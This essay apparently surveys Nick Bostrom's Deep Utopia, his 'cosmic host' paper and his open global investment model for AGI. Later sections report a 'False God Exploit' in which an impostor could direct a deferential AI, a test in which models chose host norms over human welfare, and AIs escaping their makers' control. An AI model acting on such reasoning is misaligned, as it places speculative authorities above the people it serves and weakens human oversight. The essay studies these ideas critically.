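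Traditions can work in the same way. If a ritual requires members of a community to take part, robots performing it wouldn't keep it going. Alexander finds the two-person scheme gimmicky and wants a purpose that doesn't depend on someone else deciding to provide it. The best he can find in the book is religious observance and similar secular practices, such as honoring a dead grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her. None of this offers the chance to cure a disease or end a war, but Alexander replies that most people don't do such things now, and few of them think their lives are worthless as a result.

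Bostrom's more ambitious answer is what he calls quiet values. These are subtle reasons for acting, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life and relationships a beautiful shape. He suggests that people overlook them because hunger, injustice and pain are so urgent, just as sunlight hides the stars during the day. Once the urgent problems were solved, it would make sense to give these reasons more weight.

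The comparison works only if a reason's proper weight depends on what else is going on. A critic could say that keeping a promise to a grandmother matters just as much after the end of famine as before, and ranks higher only because more important concerns have gone. On that view, utopians who cared intensely about small things would be exaggerating their importance. Bostrom can fairly reply that people already adjust in this way without seeming foolish. Families care much more about how the table is laid in peacetime than in wartime, and it would be odd to insist that only one of these attitudes is right.

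### Interest, fulfilment and meaning

Bostrom separately considers whether life in utopia would be interesting. This question is about more than boredom, since a person can be fascinated by something that doesn't deserve it. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which The Economist cites for comparison, an immortal called Peer is terribly bored and engineers himself new passions. He writes operas, pushes at the boundaries of mathematics and eventually prefers to think about table legs. This cures his boredom, but a reader may well feel that his life is now less interesting.

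Art and science might run out in this sense if a person lived long enough to learn all the profound truths a human mind can grasp. Bostrom suggests that people could keep adjusting what they find interesting and learn to notice ever finer differences, though this is uncomfortably close to what Peer does. He also points out that some goods can be enjoyed again and again. A person might exhaust Shakespeare after decades of study, but their 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

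How much interest a person adds also depends on scale. Any one person adds almost nothing of interest to the whole universe, in utopia or today, but can add a good deal to a family or a town, and families and towns would remain in a solved world. *New Book Summary* makes the related point that people want good lives, which is different from wanting dramatic stories. Hardly anyone would choose a war over a peaceful decade because it makes a better film.

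If fulfilment depends partly on developing one's abilities, someone who had developed all of them might have no room left to grow. Bostrom notes that growth already slows sharply with age. A toy xylophone does more for a one-year-old than any lecture will do for a student, yet most students wouldn't want to be one year old again, because they can now think and feel in more sophisticated ways. If growth stopped altogether, he imagines life as a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns under fixed rules and within fixed limits. He also prefers to ask about the optimal trajectory rather than the optimal state, so that a person could grow slowly and benefit from every stage.

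Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's book *Meaning in Life* at length. Hammerton explains that for Metz, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that on this theory life in a solved world would lack a crucial ingredient, since machines would produce whatever value there was to produce. But he says people could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has today, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough.

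A doctor's life seems more meaningful than the life of someone who only admires doctors, but this comparison assumes a world with patients. There, an admirer who could have helped the sick and didn't has failed at something. The same admirer would fail nobody in a world without disease. It is an open question whether the doctor's life is meaningful because it does good or because the doctor responds to a need. Metz's theory was contested long before Bostrom took it up. *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism* (Metz, 2015) replied to thirteen critics in a single journal issue. Metz has praised *Deep Utopia* as "brilliant" and "important" in an endorsement on Bostrom's website, which suggests that he doesn't think it misuses his work.

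Bostrom then develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which holds that a life gets its meaning from a purpose that takes in much of it and comes from beyond the person's everyday concerns. A person can find such a purpose by loving the good virtuously, even without producing anything good. Hammerton considers the theory plausible and somewhat original, but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. One plausible theory on which utopian lives have meaning shows only that such meaning hasn't been ruled out.

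### Lectures, a fox and a space heater

*Deep Utopia* is partly a work of fiction, which makes it harder to tell what Bostrom is asserting. An older, fictional Bostrom gives a week-long lecture course, with handouts and set readings, to students who interrupt him. Three friends, Kelvin, Firafix and Tessius, gatecrash the course and discuss it at the public baths. The auditorium's name keeps changing, from Philip Morris to Exxon to Enron. The last lecture is in the new FTX Theatre, and a college dean cancels it before the speaker can reveal the meaning of life.

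Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* reports that this structure let Bostrom distance himself somewhat from his ideas and attack them from different sides. A claim in a lecture is therefore spoken by a character, possibly in jest, and some of the objections come from students Bostrom also invented. The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) quotes him describing his actual views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning, and not yet properly developed".

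The set readings include two fables. In one, a fox called Feodor joins forces with a pig to end suffering in the forest, and they fail. Alexander could find only a very vague connection between this story and the lectures. In the other, which bears directly on Bostrom's subject, a rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater, which has treated him better than any person has. The heater has no preferences, so the trustees connect it to an AI, and it becomes conscious, superintelligent and perhaps divine. A character then asks what the trustees should have done if the heater, early on, had asked to go back to being a heater. People who could redesign themselves would face the same question about their own upgrades, and Bostrom leaves it unanswered.

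He is more direct in interviews. He told Clearer Thinking he is ultimately optimistic that people could have a wonderful existence in a world that didn't need them, though it would differ greatly from human life now and might require them to give up some values. He said the book doesn't argue for a thesis but has "a secret purpose". Some group, perhaps in an AI company or a government, may one day have to decide what the long-term future should be like, and he would like them to have first read something that put them in a generous and playful frame of mind.

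A story may well be better than a treatise at changing someone's frame of mind, but it is less good at helping them decide. Hammerton regrets that Bostrom never returns to the reasons he gives at the start for taking the subject seriously, and that he doesn't explain how different kinds of value trade off. A group choosing humanity's future would need to know how much meaning it could give up for a given amount of joy. Hammerton calls the form "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment". The Spectator's reviewer liked all the parts but thought they amounted to four or five books that didn't belong together. Kirkus Reviews put Deep Utopia on its list of the best books of 2024.

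### Objections

Smith complains that Bostrom mostly neglects class. Machines and the wealth they produce will have owners, and Smith doubts that the elites of Silicon Valley will share their income with the people of Pakistan or Chad. Bostrom replies that he leaves out governance on purpose, along with the technical problem of making AI safe and the question of how to treat digital minds. He thinks most effort should go into those problems, but that somebody should at some point ask what comes after them. That is a reasonable division of labour, and asking what life would be like in a fair and peaceful world doesn't mean predicting one. But this doesn't address Smith's further worry that people who believe in a coming paradise may excuse anything done to reach it.

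Bostrom gives some attention to distribution. He argues that abundance can last only if humanity coordinates to limit its numbers, because a growing population would eventually consume any surplus. Settling space wouldn't remove the problem. If settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows a thousandfold between year 100 and year 1,000, while a population that doubles every 25 years grows about 69 billion-fold. So even this utopia depends on a political decision about who may have children, and how many.

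Alexander also complains that Bostrom hardly considers politics as a source of purpose. Many philosophers have thought it the highest human activity, and people in a solved world would still have things to argue about. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Someone would have to decide whether such zones should be legal, and whether to rescue a climber who changed their mind while falling. An AI could advise, but citizens might reasonably want to decide for themselves.

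Those zones also bear on the objection that artificial purposes are hollow. Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He argues that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training, and that if a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and regimen exactly what they would lift in two years, there would be little reason to watch. If athletes had artificial bodies, the best body would win, and people would have to argue about which bodies were fair. The Economist points to chess, which has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess is good evidence that people keep competing at things machines do better, but it doesn't answer Alexander's point about prediction, because no computer can yet predict which of two evenly matched players will win.

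Bostrom could extend his account of golf to cover this. If the rules of a game can forbid helicopters, they can also forbid forecasts, or require every player to use an ordinary body chosen at random. Alexander takes this further and imagines people who temporarily forget utopia to live as Napoleon. But the more a game has to hide from its players, the more it looks like a break from utopia rather than a purpose within it. Bostrom wrote several fables for the book, but none is set in the solved world. Alexander would have liked a story that was, since he isn't sure he could write one whose characters seemed happy and fulfilled to an outsider.

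Davis and the economist Robin Hanson both doubt that people like us would run the world the book describes. Davis thinks it a fantasy that humans with desires that evolved on the African savanna would preside over a world where anyone can become anything. She expects that they would change, and would want to, so she wonders what world Bostrom is really writing about. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also considers such people unlikely to stay in control, and says he is more interested in what far more capable creatures would do.

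Bostrom expects change too, and his preference for trajectories over end states gives him part of an answer. A person might become unrecognisable through many steps, each of which they understood and wanted at the time. He also denies that leaving things as they are is the safe or neutral choice. In a footnote quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and announcing that the most important thing is to preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendour, including its predators. Readers who imagine themselves as part of that ecosystem may be less willing to leave nature alone.

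Hanson's other criticism, that the values Bostrom examines are those of "leftist academics in rich Western societies", is harder to answer. He says that people from most other times and places would find little in the book about honour, conquest or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Bostrom describes deep utopia as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions reveal what human values are made of. The thought experiment can do this even if the future never looks like deep utopia, but its results depend on whose values it examines. Hanson overstates his case a little, since ancestors, ritual and religion are all among the purposes that Bostrom thinks would survive. But they appear mainly as things for individuals to do, and someone who cares above all about the glory of their clan would also want to know what would happen to the clan itself.

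## The cosmic host: whether AI should respect norms from beyond Earth

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that beings far more powerful than humans may already exist, and that they may have something like norms for the whole cosmos. If so, people may have reason to build a superintelligence that respects those norms as well as serving its makers. In *Deep Utopia*, humans decide among themselves what to do with a solved world. Bostrom mentioned such powerful beings only once in that book, according to *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024), a column on the paper in the magazine Mindplex.

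The paper is a 16-page outline in bullet points, marked version 0.5, and most of its claims are hedged with "may" or "might". Radio Bostrom's audio narration, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), came out on 8 August 2024, so the draft existed less than four months after FHI closed. Bostrom lists only his website address under his name, whereas his 2022 draft on ethics lists FHI. He also thanks Toby Newberry, MRI's director, for comments. These details make it a little more likely that the paper belongs to MRI, but Newberry had worked at FHI too.

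### What would count as a host

A cosmic host is an entity or set of entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". A concordat is an agreement between powers, and the largest scale means everything that exists, including any other universes. Bostrom suggests a host might consist of galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, one or more gods, or a mixture of these.

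Cosmic norms are whatever serves as norms at a cosmic scale. They might come from explicit cooperation, or from patterns of behavior that each party follows because the others do, as drivers keep to one side of the road. Bostrom compares them to the rules of a club, the customs of a culture and the Geneva Conventions.

Bostrom's definition of a cosmic host requires power, but not goodness or having created anything, so a god could qualify but a host need not be a god. Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, nevertheless calls the host God, because it would do what people have always expected gods to do. Cannon, a Mormon who hopes that technology will make humans superhuman, restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". The result fits a theology with many Gods better than most forms of monotheism, since the members of Bostrom's host may quarrel. AI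 and Faith's *Superintelligence and the Cosmic Host* uses "cosmic host" for divine messengers and celestial forces and contrasts them with machine intelligence, whereas Bostrom's host could include machines.

An alien civilisation that humans might one day meet would be the host only if it dominated the cosmos as a whole. A civilisation that had settled a thousand stars could still be as subject to cosmic norms as humans are. The host might be somewhere humans can never reach or see.

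Cosmic norms also differ from moral truth. They are facts about what powerful agents want or have agreed to, so a person who thinks cruelty is wrong whatever anyone wants can still ask whether those norms are good, as they can about a country's laws. Bostrom leaves open how the two are related. Morality might partly consist of cosmic norms, or it might be separate but still require people to respect them, as it requires visitors to follow the rules of a house. The host might also know more about ethics than humans do, since it would know more about almost everything else. In the LessWrong dialogue *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, the AI researcher davidad goes further and bases ethics entirely on coordination among minds across the multiverse, who choose which simulations to run.

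### Norms inside norms

The underlying account of norms comes from *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), in which Bostrom says that a society's moral norms are the rules that people's reactions would follow if they corrected their plain errors. These can differ from the rules people profess, because people can misdescribe their own standards, and from the rules their actual blame follows, because people make mistakes. Suppose villagers shun a woman for poisoning a well she never touched. They would stop if they learned the facts, so what she did broke no norm of theirs.

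The correction has to be small, because an accused person can often point out a factual mistake but can't make the accusers reflect for a million years. Bostrom observes that if only that much reflection would change their minds, the accused still has "a bucket of filth poured over" their head.

Communities are part of larger communities, and each can have its own norms. A surgeon, for example, belongs to a family, a hospital, a profession, a country and humanity. Bostrom conjectures that the norms of a cosmic host may be at the top of this hierarchy. To explain why anyone lower down should care about those norms, he imagines a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. Only the junior manager can affect the worker directly, but a worker who knows what the senior manager wants can better predict what the junior manager will do.

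Higher norms can also override lower ones. Someone accused of breaking a local rule can argue that the rule conflicts with a more general one, as people do when they invoke human rights against a local custom. Bostrom adds that this defense probably works only if the accusers can accept it without much reflection. By that standard, appealing to the norms of a cosmic host would not work as a defense on Earth today.

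Bostrom expects the gap between practice and ideal to be smaller at the cosmic level than among humans. Superintelligent beings with plenty of time may already have done the reflecting that humans can only imagine, and changed their conduct to match. If he is right that powerful beings would have used their time this way, cosmic norms are more than the habits of the powerful.

### The argument in steps

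Put as a series of steps, the argument of the 2024 paper is this:

1. A cosmic host probably exists. (This rests on the simulation argument or on a very large universe, unless there is a god or humans later create a host themselves.)
2. The host may care what happens in places it doesn't directly control, perhaps including Earth.
3. The host may be able to influence such places anyway, or may come to control them later. (This rests on the simulation argument, on later contact, or on cooperation between agents that cannot communicate.)
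4. Its members may want similar things, or coordinate well enough to have common norms. (Across great distances, coordination rests on cooperation without communication.)
5. Humans would then have prudential reason to respect those norms, because the host could treat them, or things they care about, better or worse depending on what they do.
6. They would also have moral reason, on any of the three connections between cosmic norms and morality.
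7. A superintelligence would affect the cosmos far more than humans do now, and would be better at working out what the norms are.
8. Humans therefore have both kinds of reason to make any superintelligence they build a good "cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and doesn't insist on having its own way.

Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, starts from the idea that a technologically mature civilisation could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people like its ancestors. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that end up doing so, and N the average number of histories that each of them simulates. If every history contains the same number of people, the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is

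fN / (fN + 1)

If 1% of civilisations run 10,000 simulated histories each, then 100/101 of all histories, or about 99%, are simulated. So we probably live in a simulation unless nearly all civilisations die out before they can run simulations or nearly all choose not to. The argument doesn't rule out either exception, so it doesn't show that we live in a simulation. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique posted on LessWrong in early 2026, Bostrom once put the probability that we do at 20% to 30% but now declines to give a figure.

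The argument for a cosmic host from a large universe doesn't depend on computer simulations. We can observe only part of space. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and doesn't loop back on itself, then it is infinite. In that case, anything with a real chance of happening in one region happens in infinitely many. Bostrom considers it arguably unlikely that the part we can observe contains other civilisations, so most of this host would be too far away for any signal ever to reach us. He adds that some theories of cosmic inflation, and perhaps string theory, would also imply other universes.

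Cooperation between agents who can't communicate is the strangest of the three ideas. Suppose that you and a stranger in an unreachable galaxy each care about what happens in the other's region. Each of you can give up one unit of value at home to do something there that the other values at three units. Neither will ever learn what the other did. But if the stranger reasons much as you do, your decision to give is evidence that the stranger gives too. If it raises that probability by c, your expected gain is

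3c − 1

and giving is worthwhile when c is greater than one third. Supporters call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. Many decision theorists reject it, because your choice can't cause the stranger's. Even on the supporters' reasoning, as *What can we say about the cosmic host* explains, the amount of cooperation depends on how similar the agents are.

Bostrom suggests why distant beings might care about human conduct. Host member A may want humans to act in a certain way because member B predicts how humans act and treats A accordingly. A may also be benevolent. Bostrom compares a host that could intervene but holds back to parents who want their child to take over the family farm. They could inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, but they might think that overbearing and simply hope the child chooses to farm.

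### Which host does the work

Different kinds of host support different steps of the argument. Simulators could reward or punish people directly, which makes the prudential reason easy to understand. But a single simulator isn't a community, and its wishes would be more like commands than norms. A very large universe would contain a community, but most of its members could never interact with us, so the argument would depend almost entirely on the disputed reasoning about similar agents.

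Bostrom is right that several possible routes to a host raise the probability that one exists. But that probability doesn't transfer directly to the conclusion, because the later steps have to be true of the same host. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), a follow-up to the LessWrong critique, reports a debate among AI models about Bostrom's paper. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, made the similar objection that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens need entirely different justifications.

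A host that humans create later could give people a reason to behave well today if they expected it to reward them. For example, an AI built in 2040 could reward people in 2050 for what they did in 2026. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't require the loops in time that Mindplex suggests to explain how a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet could be active now. But the host's values would depend on how humans had built it, so it could hardly give them independent guidance on how to build it.

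Other possible hosts would take no interest in us, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* collects examples from writing about extraterrestrial life. Sandberg and two colleagues have proposed that advanced civilisations might sleep for billions of years, until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. The futurist John Smart thinks they may retreat into ever smaller and denser forms, and avoid contact so that younger civilisations develop in their own ways. There may also be no agreement yet, in which case humans would help set the norms and have nobody to defer to.

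The paper's argument requires only that each of these points may be true. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it also makes it hard to judge how much weight to give the conclusion relative to more ordinary reasons for designing an AI one way or another.

### What the host might want done now

Bostrom argues that the host may want humans to build superintelligence. Without it, this region has little to offer the host, because humans don't know the cosmic norms and have little power beyond one planet. A superintelligence wholly aligned with the host would also pose little risk to it, because the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

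Bostrom thinks the host probably wouldn't mind a short wait, but would mind a delay that made it much more likely that superintelligence never came. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead over its rivals stops to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause limits itself because the rivals eventually catch up. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban all advanced models for six months. He considers the ban more likely to become permanent, because attitudes might harden and enforcement agencies might grow while it is in force.

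The paper only partly supports Mindplex's conclusion that Bostrom is warming to the idea of building superintelligence fast. Bostrom also writes that the host may prefer humans to solve the alignment problem first, provided the wait doesn't much increase the risk of permanent failure. He can't tell whether an earlier superintelligence would have a better or worse character, and he says the paper is not an all-things-considered assessment. When he wrote about timing again in 2026, he set aside simulations and the multiverse as "arcane".

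### How many galaxies to take

Suppose engineers have to decide how much of the universe a superintelligence should claim for humanity. They could design it to take every galaxy its probes can reach, or to take one galaxy for humans and leave the rest alone until it has learned whether anyone else has a claim to them. Taking everything seems to serve human interests better, but it would violate a plausible cosmic norm that newcomers shouldn't take everything they can reach.

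The conflict is smaller than it looks if human wants are easy to satisfy. Bostrom says that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everything within reach is worth 100 to humans and a single galaxy is worth 99. Let q be the probability that a host exists that would take everything away from a civilisation that tried to grab it all. The greedy design, which tries to take everything, is worth 100(1 − q), and the modest design, which settles for one galaxy, is worth 99. The modest design is therefore better for humans whenever q is above 1%.

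Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would get a very different answer. If a thousand galaxies are within reach, that person values one of them at 0.1, and restraint is the better choice only if q is above 99.9%. Utilitarians who follow the reasoning of Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste are close to this position. Fear of the host would hardly restrain them, so they would need a moral reason to hold back.

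If the engineers adopted Bostrom's humility, they would choose the modest design and would not settle the final shares themselves. He lists several ways the cosmos might divide influence, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of available energy, and extra votes for the old or the powerful. Humans shouldn't pick the one that seems fairest to them and insist on it. Bostrom would also be uneasy with the calculation itself, because he suspects that a "hard maximizing mindset" may be a vice and writes that "game theory may be morally suspect".

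Bostrom does leave room for an AI to favour its creators. *Base Camp* suggests that an AI might be both a good cosmic citizen and a good child, who cherishes its parents and looks after them in their old age. He thinks even a little of this favouritism might benefit humans a great deal.

### Whether anyone can know the norms

Responses to the paper have come mostly from forums and religious writers rather than philosophy journals. Bostrom doesn't appear to have answered them, so readers have to infer how he would reply from what he had already written.

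The most obvious objection is that nobody knows what the host wants. In *Base Camp*, Bostrom replies that people can at least guess. He says they should avoid harming local things that the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone gains, secure resources and later place them under cosmic norms, and be modest and willing to learn. *What can we say about the cosmic host* calls this kind of humility "epistemically sensible but practically weak", because following a norm requires knowing what it is.

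The guess about resources shows how little evidence there is. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the absence of visible alien civilisations. If old civilisations exist and have matured morally, they seem to have chosen not to colonise everything, so humans probably shouldn't either. Both guesses are reasonable given their assumptions, but we would also see no sign of other civilisations if none existed.

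*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposes looking for shared norms by imagining a very diverse population of intelligent beings who all try to give the same answer to a moral question without communicating. They know only the question and the pressures that any successful civilisation faces. The answer they would converge on is a candidate for a shared norm. "Don't steal" might not qualify, because it presupposes separate owners, and a civilisation of merged minds might have no use for the idea. The method works only to the extent that people can tell which of their assumptions are particular to Earth.

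Bostrom's better reply is that humans could wait, keeping their options open until a superintelligence can work out the norms or until they hear from the host directly. As he acknowledges, this assumes that whoever is in charge later will want to follow the norms. If prudence is enough motivation, a well-informed superintelligence will follow them whoever builds it. If moral motivation is also needed, people have to instil it beforehand, without yet knowing what the norms require. Even a superintelligence might not be able to establish by thought alone that a host exists, and might have to search the sky for evidence.

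### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Bostrom makes a similar argument when he writes that cosmic cooperation seems "well worth some investment" if it has even a small chance of working.

The 2024 argument begins differently, because Bostrom thinks a host probably exists. But each further step lowers the probability that the whole argument holds. If a host is 90% likely and steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance that all four hold is about 11%. People insure their houses against much less likely events, so this may justify some precautions, but it seems a weak reason to redesign AI around norms we don't know.

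Pascal's critics replied that a different god might reward disbelief. Similarly, a simulator studying how civilisations behave when they think nobody is watching might be annoyed by one that behaved well to impress an observer. In the example of the galaxies, if a host that punishes restraint is exactly as likely as one that punishes greed, the calculation narrowly favours greed again. Bostrom's argument works only if hosts that like cooperation are more probable than hosts that dislike it. This is plausible for a host with many members, who would have needed to cooperate to agree on any norms, but much less clear for a lone simulator.

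*Base Camp* ends with a list of questions for future research, including how to deal with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. Bostrom does suggest an attitude, using the example of a bumblebee that strays into the house. One good reason to rescue it, he writes, is to "play C with the great unknown", where C stands for cooperate. But he doesn't think the rescuer has to multiply the value of a bee by the number of bees and devote a lifetime to saving them.

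That restraint keeps the idea from taking over a person's life, but it weakens the prudential argument. If people shouldn't let tiny chances of enormous stakes determine what they do, that includes a tiny chance that the host will punish them. The case for respecting the host's norms would then have to rest more on moral reasons.

### Whether humans would lose out

Bostrom objects to an exclusive focus on human welfare, but he doesn't claim that humans don't matter. His analogies, however, make deference look like a small sacrifice, because nobody in them has to give up anything very important. A passenger in a sleeping compartment leaves the window open because everyone else wants it open. A guest, who can go home, follows odd house rules, and an immigrant obeys a law that seems mildly harmful.

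Cosmic norms could require far more. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) points out that perfectly impartial aliens might still destroy humanity if they could use its resources to support a larger number of other lives. Bostrom considered a similar case in *Superintelligence*, which *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, an AI that obeyed it would convert all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested giving nearly all of the accessible universe over to this goal and keeping a small preserve for people, perhaps the Milky Way.

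The 2024 paper contains no such guarantee. Cosmic citizens "may be permitted" some resources for their own purposes, but how much depends on the cosmic norms. The paper would be easier to accept if it guaranteed a minimum, such as human survival, that no norm could override. But adding one would mean insisting on a human value whatever the host thought, an attitude Bostrom wants people to give up.

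In *Base Camp* he considers the related worry that norms shaped mainly by the powerful would abandon the weak. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance when one faction of an elite allies with ordinary people against a rival faction. Powerful actors who care about the weak can also help them, even when this requires sacrifice. These points offer some hope, but the alliance forms only because the elite faction needs ordinary people, and a cosmic host might not need humans.

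*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms, which need several parties who expect one another to comply, from domination, in which a rule exists only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. Humans facing a host might be dominated in this way, and would then have every prudential reason to obey but much less moral reason.

Deferring to a cosmic host also creates risks before any host appears. In the debates between AI models, Claude Opus 4.1 called the cosmic host a flight from politics, since it leaves the question of what people should do with AI to an authority nobody can consult. Google's Gemini identified a "False God Exploit", in which anyone who convinced a deferential AI that they spoke for the host could give it orders.

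The follow-up also tested how readily models would put cosmic norms above human welfare, using 30 invented scenarios in which they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Without further instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53% of the time, reducing suffering 40% and the host's norms 7%. The models then received a constitution, a document of guiding principles, written on the assumption that a host is 90% likely to exist. This raised the share of choices favouring the host's norms by only three percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, but from 18% to 35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

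Gemini 3 Pro moved further, by 25 points, under a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and kept only reasoning about which policies similar agents should share. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* acknowledges that this version also lacked a rule prioritizing the prevention of suffering, which may explain part of the change. Most results come from three runs per scenario on models that newer ones have replaced. Still, they suggest that an AI may subordinate human interests without believing in a host, if it reasons as one of many similar agents.

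### Hosts that want opposite things

Bostrom accepts that members of the host might be in conflict. He points out that two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them, so enemies can support a common norm. A good cosmic citizen could act like a neutral country that provides humanitarian aid, promotes the laws of war and proposes settlements. He warns that clumsy meddling can make matters worse.

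A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an EA Forum post, is more optimistic. The commenter argues that if agents everywhere cooperate without communicating, there is a single best compromise between all their values, and anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. But two people can divide a cake in many ways without wasting any of it, so avoiding waste doesn't settle who gets what. Bostrom's voting schemes would each divide cosmic resources differently, and civilisations that can't talk to one another would all have to pick the same scheme.

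Disagreement among possible hosts could affect whether humans should try to align AI with their own values. Many members of the host may be AIs that escaped their makers' control. Bostrom notes that if such failures usually produced the same goal, those AIs might prefer that humans fail too, because the result would be another AI with that goal. If the failures produced several competing goals that each required many resources, the host might prefer that humans succeed, because human wants are easier to satisfy.

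## Open global investment: AGI built by companies the world can own

In his next working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that private companies should build AGI, that people and states around the world should be able to buy shares in them, and that the host government should regulate these companies without seizing them. He calls this the open global investment (OGI) model. He posted the first version of the paper in July and a revised one in August.

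The proposal would change less than most in this field. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo", or more exactly a model that the status quo partly resembles. He says he has no great conviction that it is right and wrote it up so that people could compare it with other options. He thinks it may be most useful as a reason to resist plans, such as nationalisation, that would take the world further from it. He intends it only for the years before full superintelligence, after which AI advisers may help people design something better.

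In the OGI model, only a company's ownership is open. The company does not have to publish its code, and the host government may insist on precautions against spies. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) had earlier examined how desirable various forms of openness in AI would be.

### Who builds, who owns and who regulates

Bostrom works out one example in detail, a single American company he calls AGI Corp. It is publicly traded, either as an ordinary corporation or as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Individuals anywhere can buy shares, as can pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. So can foreign governments, even rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, organisations that exist to benefit all of humanity acquire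 a significant portion.

Shares can carry profits and votes in different proportions. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. Founders might receive some class C shares. The United States could also offer other countries the right to buy class C shares in return for concessions, such as restricting exports of AI chips.

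The host government sets safety standards. It can block the release of products it considers unsafe and halt work on more advanced models until the company meets its conditions. In the full version of the model, the government also promises not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments can vote any shares they own, regulate the company's products at home and, if the company is a public benefit corporation, sue it in American courts for neglecting its mission.

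Investors would have to believe the host's promises. Bostrom suggests that leaders repeat them in public and preferably write them into laws and treaties. The company could lobby, hold some of its intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries, and spread its data centres over several countries so that no government could seize everything. He also describes a remote switch for the company's American data centres. Nine countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of the nine kept sending signed messages. Shutting them down would therefore take six countries acting together.

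The model's most distinctive safeguard is its shareholders' self-interest. Multinationals that build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts sometimes take on prominent local families as co-investors, because those families will then defend the project. Bostrom expects political and economic elites who own part of AGI Corp to defend it in the same way.

### One company or several

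In the one-company version (OGI-1), cooperating governments help AGI Corp get far ahead. They might subsidize it, keep advanced chips from its competitors, and let it buy those competitors without antitrust trouble. The many-company version (OGI-N) has none of this help and is close to the present situation. Bostrom doesn't choose between them because he thinks the choice depends on what kind of thing AGI is. If it is one more general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it could escape human control, the leading developer may need time to test its safeguards, which it can't take with rivals close behind.

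Competition also makes any one company's restraint less effective, because another company can sell the product it refuses to sell. If five companies decide independently and each has an 80% chance of refusing to release a dangerous product, the chance that all five refuse is about 33%.

An advocate of OGI can't claim the strengths of both versions at once. OGI-N is easy to adopt because it changes little. OGI-1 gives a careful developer room to slow down, but only after a government has suppressed or merged the rest of the industry, which would be one of the largest economic interventions in American history. Bostrom says that similar means of suppressing competitors would be available under nationalisation. That is true, but the most cautious form of OGI is still much further from the status quo than his description of the model suggests.

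### What a share would pay

For an example of the payoffs, suppose AGI Corp goes public at a value of $1.5 trillion. That is the valuation that Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Suppose too, using an invented figure, that AGI Corp later pays its owners $5 trillion a year after corporation tax and never issues new shares. Someone who owns a fraction s of the company then receives, before any tax of their own,

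s × $5 trillion

a year. A household that invested $1,500 owns a billionth of the company and gets $5,000 a year. A government that spent $15 billion owns 1% and gets $50 billion a year, which is $10,000 a head in a rich country of 5 million people and $250 a head in a poor country of 200 million. A household with no savings, in a country whose government bought no shares, gets nothing.

The most obvious objection to open global investment (OGI) is that ownership would follow existing wealth, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of that. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but he compares this with a realistic alternative in which the United States nationalises AGI and 95.8% of the world's population has no stake at all. Under OGI, governments, charities or religious organisations could at least buy shares on behalf of people who can't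 afford them.

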